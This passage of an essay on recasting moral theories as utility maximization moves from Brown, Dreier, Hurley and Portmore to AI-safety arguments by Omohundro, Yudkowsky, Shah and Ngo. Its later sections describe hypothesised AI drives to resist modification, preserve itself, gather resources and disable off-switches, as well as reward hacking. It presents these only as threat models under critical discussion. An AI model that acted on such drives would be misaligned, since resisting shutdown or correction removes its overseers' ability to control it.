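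Unlike Maurice's split, this one commits the person to a further preference. By Independence, anyone who takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice must also prefer it to a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of $2,500 and one chance of nothing. Losing either gamble means ending up with nothing after turning down $2,400, so someone who took the certain money in the first choice and the gamble in the second would violate Independence even under the finer description. Because the same outcome can appear in many lotteries with different probabilities, choices between lotteries can reveal a violation that Maurice's choices among holidays couldn't.

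The same reasoning shows what happens to a strict rule when we rewrite it as a utility function. Suppose Ruth has a rule never to disclose a client's secret. Answering a routine inquiry would be worth *g* to her, but with probability *p* her answer will give a secret away. She assigns a disclosure a utility of −*K*, and saying nothing a utility of 0. Answering therefore has an expected utility of

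(1 − *p*)*g* − *pK*,

which is above 0 exactly when *p* < *g*/(*g* + *K*). If *g* = 1 and *K* = 999, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Ruth will answer if the risk is 1 in 2,000 and stay silent if it is 1 in 500.

If she answers 1,000 inquiries, each with an independent 1-in-2,000 risk of disclosing a secret, the probability that she discloses at least one is about 39%. Raising *K* to 999,999 lowers the threshold to one in a million, but no finite *K* lowers it to zero. If her possible gains have an upper limit, she can set *K* above it and so never knowingly disclose a secret. She will still risk disclosure for some gains, which someone who treats the rule as absolute would not do.

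This makes Ruth's behavior partly predictable. Suppose we see her accept a 1-in-2,000 risk and refuse a 1-in-500 risk for the same gain. Then *K* must be between 499 and 1,999 times *g*. For a gain that is ten times as valuable to her, she must accept a 1-in-250 risk and refuse a 1-in-50 risk. If she doesn't, no utility function of this form describes her.

A person who refuses any risk of disclosure, whatever the gain, violates Continuity. She ranks disclosure below silence and silence below a safe answer, but no lottery over disclosure and a safe answer is exactly as good to her as silence. A real-valued function can represent her refusals only if it gives no weight to anything she could gain by answering, so that *g* = 0. One such function gives 1 to every history without a disclosure and 0 to every other history. An agent who maximizes it always minimizes the probability of a disclosure,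 even if a tiny reduction costs a fortune.

The infinite penalty from Nozick's footnote isn't a real number, so a utility function that uses it lies outside von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The penalty also gives any option with a nonzero chance of a breach an expected utility of negative infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk ranks no better than a certain breach. A lexical ranking distinguishes the two by comparing options first on their risk of a breach and using everything else only to break ties. But since most acts carry some slight risk, exact ties are rare and an agent's other goals would hardly ever matter.

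### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Defenders of absolute rules can reject expected utility, so the calculation about Ruth's secrets doesn't refute them. But they still have to say what people should do when an act might break a rule. In Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. The prohibition on intentionally killing innocent people protects him if he has no idea what he is about to do, but not if he means to kill them, and we don't know which is true.

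An absolutist might forbid shooting if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. Since there is nearly always some chance, she could never shoot, and by the same reasoning a court that must never punish an innocent person could never punish anyone. She might instead apply the prohibition only when she is certain that the skier is innocent, but then it would almost never apply. The remaining option is to permit shooting only if the probability that he is innocent is below some threshold.

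Jackson and Smith object that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid the two together. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers on different slopes are each about to kill ten people. Each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, so shooting either one is permissible. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the two shootings taken together are forbidden. The threshold therefore lets someone shoot both skiers if they decide about them one at a time, but not if they plan both shootings in advance.

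Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the prohibition protects individual people. Each skier has a claim not to be killed if he is innocent, but the 4% chance that he is innocent is below the threshold. The 7.8% chance that at least one of them is innocent violates no one's claim, because the two skiers together are not a further person. So both shootings are permissible, whether we consider them separately or together.

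This is a good reply if the reason for the rule is what we owe to each potential victim. It doesn't help if two separate acts each put the same person at a 4% risk, because his total risk is then above the threshold. It also doesn't help someone who wants to keep her own record clean, such as Pettit's pacifist who minimizes her own violence. Her record combines her treatment of everyone, so the 7.8% matters to her.

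An absolutist could also apply the threshold to a person's whole life, as a fixed allowance of risk. Then whether someone may shoot a skier today would depend partly on how many unrelated risks they took years ago.

A finite penalty avoids this problem as long as the utilities of separate results add together. If shooting each skier has positive expected utility, shooting both has the sum of the two, which is also positive. The agent is consistent in this way because the risk it accepts grows with the stakes. The table compares three ways of treating a rule when the agent could also refuse and take no risk.

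| Treatment of a breach | 1-in-2,000 risk, gain of 1 | 1-in-500 risk, gain of 1 | 1-in-500 risk, gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty of 999 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Infinite penalty or lexical priority | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fixed threshold of 1 in 1,000 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

No finite penalty for the breach itself produces the choices in the bottom row. An agent who refuses a 1-in-500 risk of breach for a gain of 10 must assign the breach a penalty of more than 4,990. She should then also refuse any risk above 1 in 4,991 for a gain of 1, but the agent in the bottom row accepts a risk of 1 in 2,000 for that gain.

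But a utility function can produce that row if outcomes may include the risks an agent took. We can penalize running a risk of more than 1 in 1,000, whether or not a breach follows, and make the penalty larger than any possible gain. This has the drawback that Dreier identified for Maurice's choices. "No breach, after a 1-in-500 risk" and "no breach, after a 1-in-2,000 risk" become different outcomes, so we can no longer infer what the agent must do at one level of risk from what she does at another. Whole histories permit distinctions this fine because they include every act the agent performs. Rohin Shah later relied on this fact in arguing about AI agents.

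## Objections to recasting moral theories, from 1988

Critics have raised three easily confused objections to the recipe for ranking outcomes. Some say the recipe fails for certain theories, some say it works only as a notational trick, and some say a ranking can match all of a theory's verdicts yet misstate why acts are right. The replies to these objections differ, and answering one can make another harder to answer.

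### Theories that no single ranking fits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, tried to make recasting as easy as possible and then asked which theories still could not be recast. He treats the outcome of an act, in the recipe's broad sense, as an entire possible world. A choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds to choose from. He represents a moral theory as a function *R*, where *R*(*i*, *A*) is the set of worlds that agent *i* may choose from the set *A*. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the permissible worlds in every situation are the ones that rank highest.

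This definition requires only that the ranking and the moral theory yield the same verdicts. The ranking doesn't have to explain why acts are right, and "the good" just names whatever we ought to maximize, much as "phlogiston" named whatever burning bodies give off. The definition still has content, because such a name may refer to nothing. Burning bodies turned out to give off no such substance, and a moral theory may imply that there is no one thing we ought to maximize.

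Brown proves that a theory meets his definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

1. Agent neutrality: any two agents who face the same worlds may choose the same ones, so *R*(*i*, *A*) = *R*(*j*, *A*).
2. No moral dilemmas: every situation contains a permissible option, so *R*(*i*, *A*) is never empty.
3. Dominance: if *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong in one situation, then *y* is wrong in every situation where *x* is available.

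A theory with one ranking for everybody meets all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two worlds, placing *y* at least as high as *x* if *y* is permissible when they are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, every pair gets a ranking. The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose *z* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *x*, but *z* ranks below *x*. Then *z* is wrong when the only alternative is *x*, so by dominance it is also wrong when all three are available. In that choice *y* must be wrong too, because if it were permissible, dominance would make *z* wrong when the only alternative is *y*, and *z* is permissible then. By the same reasoning *x* is wrong. All three worlds would then be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

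Nozick's side constraints violate agent neutrality because they can require people to make opposite choices between the same two worlds. If Ruth and Omar each had to choose between a world in which only Ruth lies and one in which only Omar lies, Ruth ought to choose the second and Omar the first. An absolute ban on violating rights also leads to dilemmas if rights can conflict.

Dominance rules out theories that accept less than the best. Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, 80 becomes permissible although 100 is still available. A theory that permits whatever is best either for everyone or for everyone except the agent has the same problem. Suppose you can give the same benefit to both yourself and a stranger, to only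 the stranger, or to only yourself. Benefiting only the stranger is permissible, and benefiting only yourself is wrong. If you can no longer benefit both, benefiting only yourself becomes permissible although you can still benefit only the stranger.

### What relaxing the conditions achieves

Recasters already use agent-relative rankings for cases like Ruth's and Omar's. Brown considers representing these with a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person. Everyone could then maximize one thing, their own respect for rights, just as two runners can share the goal of winning though each needs a different result. But if one such ranking fits a theory, many do. Nobody ever has to choose between a world considered as Ruth's and a world considered as Omar's, so we can change how those pairs rank against each other without changing any of the theory's verdicts. Brown concludes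 that agent-relative theories tell us to maximize many things, a different one for each person. He makes the same objection to rankings that depend on which alternatives are available.

Incomplete rankings, in which some worlds are incomparable, don't help much either. Brown argues that an option should count as permissible if no other option beats it. If he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain, he can take you to Salisbury Cathedral as long as no sight is more impressive, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable. A finite set always contains an option that nothing beats, so dilemmas remain impossible. The 80% theory now fits an incomplete ranking, but not a unique one, because its verdicts don't always determine whether two worlds are equal or incomparable.

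Brown mentions another way out but doesn't pursue it. In his model, any agent can face any set of worlds, but in reality Omar may never be able to choose a world that Ruth could choose. If so, agent neutrality doesn't constrain their choices at all. Dominance doesn't constrain choices either if the description of a world includes the other available options, as in Maurice's finely described holidays, because no world then appears in two different situations. Only the ban on dilemmas still rules anything out. The ranking is also no longer unique, because worlds that nobody could choose between can go in either order.

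Defenders can reply that they do not need a unique ranking. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore wants the definition of act-consequentialism to include theories that Brown excludes, such as satisficing consequentialism, which accepts outcomes that are merely good enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define "consequentialism". The dispute over moral dilemmas is an exception, and there defenders rely on Dreier's claim that theories with dilemmas are implausible.

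Brown regards the limits on recasting as good news for consequentialists, because a view that every moral theory satisfied would be empty. Opponents of consequentialism seem to make the paradoxical claim that we should sometimes do less good than we could, and he suggests they could say instead that there is no such thing as the good.

### Acting for the right reasons

Some of Brown's examples are theories he invented for the purpose. Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, claims that the recipe fails even for Kant and Aristotle. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. An honest customer does the same type of act, and a theory that considers only what reasons there are to pay gives both acts the same verdict. On Hurley's reading, Kant and Aristotle also judge acts by the reasons people actually act on. Kant's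 shopkeeper, who deals fairly out of self-interest, acts in accordance with duty but not as duty requires, because he doesn't act from respect for the moral law. Aristotle distinguishes doing a just act from doing it justly, which involves choosing the act for its own sake.

If the ranking ignores motives, it can't reproduce the verdict that the shopkeeper fails to act as duty requires. If it includes them, the top-ranked outcome is the one where the agent does the right thing for reasons Kant or Aristotle would approve. Hurley says that such a ranking isn't a substantive version of consequentialism, since it only restates the original theory with the emphasis on right action taking place.

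A common reply is that judgments about motives concern the person's character and leave the verdict on the act unchanged. Hurley answers by comparing acts with beliefs. Someone can hold a true belief for bad reasons, and when we deny that it is knowledge, we are evaluating the belief as well as the believer. Whether Kant thought of acts this way is disputed, and Hurley claims only that the reading is plausible. His second alternative also troubles some recasters more than others. A ranking that merely restates Kant's theory is useless to someone who hopes to improve on it, but it is what we should expect if the two theories differ only in notation.

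### Gimmicks and discoveries

Nozick worried that rewriting constraints as goals was "gimmicky", a word Peter Vallentyne used in the title of his 1988 paper, *Gimmicky Representations of Moral Theories*. Putting a theory in a new form is not wrong in general, so the objection needs a criterion for which representations are gimmicky.

One warning sign is that the same method works for almost any pair of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by starting with the view that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, then adding that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximizes happiness. The result is formally a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. We could also turn Kant's theory into one about God's will by adding that God wills us to respect humanity. If this method lets consequentialism absorb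 Kant's theory, it also lets Kant's theory absorb consequentialism, so the possibility of translation shows nothing special about either.

The added claim can still be a discovery if there are independent grounds for it. William Paley, writing around 1800, held that an act is right if it accords with God's will and that God wills us to maximize happiness because he is perfectly good. This is a substantive belief about God, and Paley argued for it. A ranking that only copies verdicts has no such support, and it can look odd on its own. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, quotes Christopher Woodard's objection that these rankings assign very different values to acts that are otherwise morally alike. To match an absolute rule against lying, for example, a ranking must treat Ruth's lie today as infinitely worse than the same lie by her tomorrow.

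A recast might also be a discovery if it answers questions the original theory left open. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a deontologist should rank an act that has an equal chance of fulfilling an obligation and of being morally neutral. Martin Peterson thinks recasting lets us ask whether people should maximize the number of duties they actually fulfill or the number they can expect to fulfill. Andrew Schroeder (not the Schroeder who gave the example of Franz, Hans and Jens) doubts that such questions always make sense. A Kantian may judge an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and the maxim settles whether she meets her obligation, whatever happens afterward. An answer in terms of probabilities would then come from decision theory, not Kant. Schroeder is more hopeful about the work of Seth Lazar, who recasts certain deontological theories only to extend them to uncertain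 cases and tries to respect their other commitments.

Ruth's rule about her clients' secrets illustrates the difference. A finite penalty for disclosure implies how much risk she must accept for a larger gain. She may reject that implication on reflection, so the penalty is a hypothesis about her that could be wrong. A function that gives 1 to whatever her rule permits and 0 to everything else can't be wrong about the rule, because we used the rule to write it.

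### Dreier's case for treating the two as one theory

The remaining objection is that matching the original theory's verdicts isn't enough. Marius Baumann's *Consequentializing and Underdetermination* (2019) borrows the term "underdetermination" from the philosophy of science, where it refers to cases in which the same data fit rival theories. Paley and an ordinary utilitarian may agree about which acts are right, yet Paley explains their rightness by God's will and the utilitarian by the value of happiness.

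Dreier (2011), in *In Defense of Consequentializing*, denies that any such disagreement remains after recasting. He combines the claim that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart with what he calls the Extensionality Thesis, that only a theory's verdicts matter. His example is John Rawls's view that equality doesn't make an outcome good but does help to make right the acts that produce it. Suppose you agree with Rawls, while Dreier holds the recast theory and calls equality a good feature of outcomes. You and Dreier seem to disagree, but equality affects which acts are right in the same way in both theories, and Dreier thinks you would soon see that only the notation differs.

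Dreier argues more generally that we have no idea of a good state of affairs apart from our ideas about proper choice, a thought he credits to Foot. If calling an outcome better means that it is the one to choose, then every theory about what to choose is a theory about maximizing the good. Dreier accepts that the translation also works in the other direction, so every plausible theory is a version of deontology too. He prefers the consequentialist form for a practical reason: it makes differences he considers important easier to see, such as whether a theory gives different agents different aims.

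Andrew Schroeder replies that many deontologists do have a separate idea of the good. Nozick described a theory on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into forbidden and permitted ones. The constraint also has a different basis, which is human rationality and the separateness of persons. Someone who holds this theory has good reason to call happiness "good" and the constraint a limit on pursuing it, so on her view the right choice can lead to a worse outcome.

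This reply seems to shift the burden of proof back to Dreier. He himself called his claim about goodness a "hunch", and the deontologist's way of speaking reflects a real difference between two parts of her theory. Dreier could still insist that moral theories have no structure beyond their verdicts, but Schroeder points out that so strong a claim would need an extensive argument.

Schroeder also points out that Dreier's account of goodness undercuts Portmore's reason for recasting. If "best" just means "the one to choose", the idea that people may always bring about the best outcome is true by definition, so it can't make one theory more plausible than another.

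### The price of a convenient notation

Someone can recast a theory purely for convenience, without claiming that the result is true or equivalent in every respect. Colyvan, Cox and Steele say that their models misrepresent or obscure the reasons deontologists would give. Andrew Schroeder worries that people who use such models forget this warning. He has the same worry about economics, decision theory, logic and linguistics, which often represent all ethical views in a consequentialist form.

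Health economists use cost-effectiveness analysis, which in its simplest form adds up health benefits and ignores who gets them. They can adjust the totals to reflect a concern for distribution. But Christopher Murray, in a major 1996 account of disability-adjusted life years (a common measure of a population's health), proposed adjusting the measure for ethical values only where people broadly agreed after deliberation. Although he cited much evidence that most people care about distribution in some way, he left distribution out because the evidence on the details conflicted. The simplest version of the model thus became the default, and Schroeder thinks decision-makers who rely on such figures have probably given distribution less weight than they meant to.

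His other example is Paul McNamara's logic of moral concepts, which uses a single ranking of possible worlds. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes may act wrongly even though the result is better than that of any permissible alternative. A single ranking puts this act just below the least good permissible act. It puts giving slightly too little to charity in the same place, although the two wrongs seem quite different. The original theory had separate orderings for goodness and constraints. Merging them keeps all the verdicts correct but loses some of the information behind them, so the distinction is hard to notice.

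### Whether recasting undermines its own appeal

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, criticizes people who recast moral theories because they find consequentialism compelling. He grants that the idea that producing the best outcome is never wrong may well be compelling, and he traces its force to a picture of action on which to act is simply to aim at producing some state of the world. On this picture, only an outcome could make an act wrong.

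The idea is no longer persuasive if some acts are responses to a situation rather than attempts to produce results. Keeping a promise responds to the fact that you made it, and respecting a right responds to the fact that someone has it. Muñoz compares these acts to belief, which also doesn't aim at producing results. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you may have a reason to make yourself believe it, perhaps through hypnosis, but not a reason of the right kind for the belief itself.

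He then argues that recasters can't keep the view of action they depend on, which is that acts consist only in aiming at results. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing has better downstream results, because one person dies instead of five. A recaster who thinks that pushing is wrong must therefore say that the act itself is bad. But on this view of action, two acts with the same downstream results can't differ in themselves.

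Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people disappear just by willing it. In one version, five people will disappear unless he makes a sixth disappear, and he does so. In the other, all six are about to disappear, and he saves the five instead of the one. The effects are the same, but deontologists say that he killed the sixth person in the first version and let him die in the second. Recasters can answer that only one of the two histories contains a killing. Muñoz replies that this takes for granted the difference between killing and letting die, which the production picture cannot explain.

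The argument doesn't affect Dreier or people who recast for convenience, since they don't appeal to the compelling idea. Muñoz admits that its targets could look for a different argument for recasting or try to discredit reasons that respond to situations. Giving up the production picture may also be harder than it sounds. In *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley attacks the standard theory of action, on which people act to bring about what they desire. According to a 2026 review of the book, if Hurley is right, anyone who keeps that theory has to accept consequentialism.

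### Portmore's defense

Portmore's own defense rests on a distinction between the feature that ultimately makes acts right and the fact that ultimately explains why they are right. For Paley, the right-making feature is that an act accords with God's will, while the final explanation is that God is perfectly good. His theory is still about God's will. Portmore constructs a theory that he calls Kantsequentialism on the same pattern:

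1. What ultimately makes an act right is that no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.
2. No alternative outranks the outcome in which the agent refrains from treating people as mere means.
3. This is so because people are ends in themselves, to whom we owe respect.

Portmore considers a theory that forbids you to murder one person to stop the mafia from murdering five, and that ultimately explains this by the respect you owe your would-be victim. He concludes that the theory is both consequentialist and deontological. If he is right, a recast theory can keep the original explanation, because that explanation can support the ranking. This also answers the charge of gimmickry, since the ranking then has a basis other than the verdicts.

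One objection is that the ranking of outcomes seems to explain little. A commenter on Portmore's essay accepted that the theory is consequentialist but said that it only mimics deontology. For W. D. Ross, the commenter wrote, the reason to keep a promise is that you made it, not how the outcomes rank. The commenter suggested a grammatical test. We donate money "in order to" help people, but we pick up a friend at the airport "because" we promised to. Portmore answered that he didn't have a good grasp of the difference between fitting a situation and promoting an outcome. On his view, even someone who runs just for the sake of running is trying to make the world one in which she runs.

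### Matching verdicts and describing motives

Neither Brown nor Portmore has to claim that a person who follows a recast rule thinks about outcomes. Brown says that consequentialism, as he uses the term, is a criterion of rightness and not a procedure for making decisions. Saying that Ruth refuses to lie because she compares histories and prefers the honest one would be a further claim.

The gangster example shows why this further claim can matter to an observer. While a security camera is running, the gangster pays for his coffee as the honest customer does, so a record of their purchases would fit either motive. But Hurley points out that the two motives lead to different acts in situations the record doesn't cover. The gangster may steal the money for the coffee, stop paying when he learns that the camera is broken, and keep the extra change if the barista gives him too much. The honest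 customer will do none of these things.

A perfect recast is different, because it matches the original theory in every possible case. We couldn't tell from anything Ruth does whether she follows her rule or maximizes the function that copies it. But the function is less useful than the rule for predicting what she will do, because we have to work out what the rule requires in a new situation before we can fill in the function's numbers. If we knew independently how much she values various outcomes, we could work out her choice in a situation nobody has considered.

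## Every policy maximizes some utility function, 2008 to 2019

The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that highly capable agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility, whatever their builders intended. If so, we could predict some of their behavior without knowing what they want. In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that every possible agent fits this description if the utility function can rate whole histories, so we cannot predict an agent's behavior from the description alone.

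### From goals to utility functions

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a goal-seeking system will try to understand and improve itself, and that a self-improving system will then clarify its goals and represent them as an economic utility function.

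*AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of Omohundro's talk on his paper, uses a chess-playing machine to explain the step from goals to utility functions. A designer can describe the goal of playing chess directly. But if the machine should also play checkers, it has to decide which game to play now and how much each one matters. A utility function settles such conflicts by giving every outcome a number.

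According to Omohundro, almost any system with a utility function will protect that function from modification. A machine whose utility function rewards making paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if someone changed the function. It will also protect itself, because a destroyed machine makes no paperclips, and gather resources, because they help it make more.

### From avoiding waste to looking coherent

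Omohundro starts with a system that already has goals, whereas the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what goes wrong for an agent that doesn't have a utility function. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a money pump like the one for Maurice's destinations. Someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice and, two free swaps later, has mushrooms again. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

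The same test works for trades with no obvious circle. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky claims more generally that if no set of relative values fits Alice's trades, she could have ended up with more of some kind of fruit and no less of any other.

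He says the argument doesn't determine how much an orange should be worth to Alice or show that she has any numbers in mind. He describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments for theorems that other people have proved, not as proofs.

The argument assumes that Alice wants fruit and that the pizza eater wants his penny. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote and adds that the penny can stand for wasted time, which an effective agent could usually have turned into something it wanted. An agent that wants nothing it could trade for loses nothing by going in circles. Filipović made a similar point about money pumps.

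Yudkowsky also discusses someone who avoids the charge of inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes. In his version of Allais's choices, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person gets to play only if she wins a coin flip, and a switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, selects the prize. Before the flip, she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the flip, she pays another penny to move it back. She could reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a chance at another $4 million. His objection, like Broome's limit on which differences between outcomes may count, is a judgment about what is worth wanting, not a mathematical one.

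Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on the online reference site Arbital, applies the idea to advanced AI. It argues that strong and general enough optimization should remove any wasteful behavior that humans can easily predict. A perfectly coherent agent may be impossible to compute, so the article claims only that we won't be able to name in advance a way in which the agent defeats itself. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016, starts from the claim that coherent decisions imply a utility function, then discusses problems such as how to build an agent with a suspend button.

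Together with Omohundro's paper, this suggests the following argument:

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will pursue dominated strategies.
2. Strong optimization removes the dominated strategies that humans could notice.
3. A highly capable agent will therefore look to us like a maximizer of expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, a maximizer has reason to preserve itself, protect its function and gather resources.
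5. A highly capable agent will therefore tend to do these things.

Yudkowsky supplies the first three steps and Omohundro the fourth. Readers have disagreed about whether Yudkowsky meant to infer the conclusion from coherence alone. Shah thought many people in AI safety implicitly made this inference. Critics have attacked the first step, as *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) does, but Shah accepted it and objected to what comes after step 3.

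### Shah's construction

Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that we can say what it would do after any history. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, defines a utility function from that policy:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects one point at every step. Any other policy collects less, so the agent maximizes U perfectly.

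The toy machine can comply with a shutdown order or override it, and then press one of three keys. Suppose it always complies and then presses key 2. U gives a point for complying, and after that a point for key 2 but none for keys 1 and 3. The machine scores 2, and no other course scores more than 1. U rewards key 2 only because we based it on what the machine does, so the machine needn't care about that key. Chance events make no difference, because U rates what the agent does after each history, however that history came about.

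Nozick had used the same two numbers for permissible and impermissible acts in 1968, and Shah noted that his own version wasn't new either. He pointed to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. They wanted to show that some reward function would prevent every problem on a list that included agents disabling their off-switches. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if it has behaved well and avoided all these problems throughout its history.

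Leike and his co-authors called this example trivial. They wrote that in practice the questions are whether a model can represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and whether the trained agent will behave as the function requires. The agent avoids bad behavior here because H excludes it by definition, and maximization adds nothing to the agent's safety.

A similar result holds even if rewards ignore how the agent reached its current state, as long as they can depend on its actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in the standard model of reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states and collects rewards, every policy is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives 0 to each action the policy sometimes takes in a state and −1 to each action it never takes there. If the policy doesn't randomize, it is the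 only optimal policy under this function. If it chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, a policy that always takes one of them does equally well.

This seems to leave the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without content, a worry Shah addresses. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries. If we watch an agent in a world without chance, the axioms require only transitive preferences, and we can always satisfy that by ranking the history it chose above the ones it didn't. The theorem has more content if outcomes are states. But it doesn't require an agent's utility function to rate states, and functions over states can't express everything people care about. Dreier had found the same gap between choices and preferences in 1996, and Shah later recommended Dreier's paper as a more thorough version of the essay.

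### The twitching robot

Shah's examples are agents that we wouldn't call goal-directed: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table listing a randomly chosen action for every possible history. Each maximizes a utility function of Shah's kind, and there is no particular way to exploit them. It's hard to see what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, since it doesn't seem to want anything that a trader could take from it.

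Shah relies on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed". Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines it in a way that fits his use, as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. In the terms used for the two pacifists, a goal-directed agent has promotional goals.

Shah answers the objection that these agents are too stupid to matter by saying that a robot could have an accurate model of the world, and know how to bring about various outcomes, without any of this knowledge affecting its movements. If "intelligent" means that knowledge must guide action toward goals, then goals are part of the definition and we haven't inferred them. Shah agrees "wholeheartedly" with the objection that nobody would build such an agent, but points out that this is an argument about what people build, which needs evidence about people. Theorems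 about rational choice don't provide that evidence.

He then turns to step 4. Omohundro's paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", and its conclusions about self-protection follow from that definition. The coherence argument shows only that a system has *some* utility function, possibly one like U, and the conclusions needn't hold for U. An argument that applied to every utility function would prove too much, because it would imply that any behavior at all leads to disaster.

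Shah thinks the same mistake underlies the common warning that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its author accidentally gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is that he stubs his toe. The warning is plausible for functions built from high-level concepts, such as one that leaves out whether people care if their experiences reflect reality, but those functions are a small and special group.

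If an agent contains an explicit utility function and computes which act maximizes it, Shah expected goal-directed behavior most of the time, since a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. He also thought people might well build goal-directed agents. He denied only that we can infer goal-directedness from an agent's intelligence, or from the fact that some utility function fits its behavior. His conclusion suggested that designers could try to build capable systems without the dangers he associated with goals.

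This argument shows that step 5 does not follow from step 3. In a 2026 exchange under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky answered that training supplies the missing premise about which utility functions capable agents will have.

### Ngo on states and trajectories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether some precise notion of coherence could save the prediction. He first notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern a person's hypothetical preferences among lotteries at a single time, while the claim about advanced AI concerns what an observer sees an agent do over a period. To connect them, we have to say what counts as an outcome when an agent makes a series of choices.

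Ngo considers two definitions of an outcome. In the first, an outcome is a state of the world at an instant. Each state then has a fixed value, and the utility of being in it is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The agent is coherent if a single assignment of values to states makes all its choices the best available. In the second, an outcome is a whole trajectory, from the beginning of the universe to its end.

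Ngo tests both definitions of an outcome, as a state and as a trajectory, on an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, although it could have stayed put. The agent is incoherent if outcomes are states. But if they are trajectories, it may prefer trajectories that go in a circle, and no sequence of choices could count as incoherent. Since Yudkowsky uses this kind of case as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that Yudkowsky can't have had trajectories in mind.

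But utility functions over states exclude some goals that seem reasonable. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No single state contains enough information to tell whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo thinks that deontologists and virtue ethicists, and almost everyone some of the time, also care about trajectories. If he is right, people who keep rules already fail to be coherent over states, and they show no sign of defeating themselves.

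Defining utility over states is also less restrictive than it looks. The traveler never returns to quite the same state, because it is a little older and remembers the trip. If those differences may matter, its three journeys no longer form a cycle, just as Maurice's holidays didn't once they were described in enough detail. We ordinarily ignore such details, but no axiom requires an agent to. For example, when someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call him inconsistent, although the second time he gets an ice cream and a memory of having refused one.

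Coarser states would not remove every loophole. An agent that is indifferent among all states can do anything without violating an axiom. If we see only a limited number of an agent's choices, we can always find strange beliefs that would make them all sensible. To exclude these cases, we have to assume that the agent isn't indifferent too often and that its beliefs are reasonable, and neither assumption comes from the theorem.

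Ngo concluded that formal coherence is no use for predicting real behavior. He preferred to speak of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment and doesn't exclude goals that people actually have. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, but that he still stood by the essay's overall argument. The dilemma he describes is the one Broome and Dreier faced over how finely to describe outcomes, and it doesn't depend on the details of those definitions.

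### One rule, three machines

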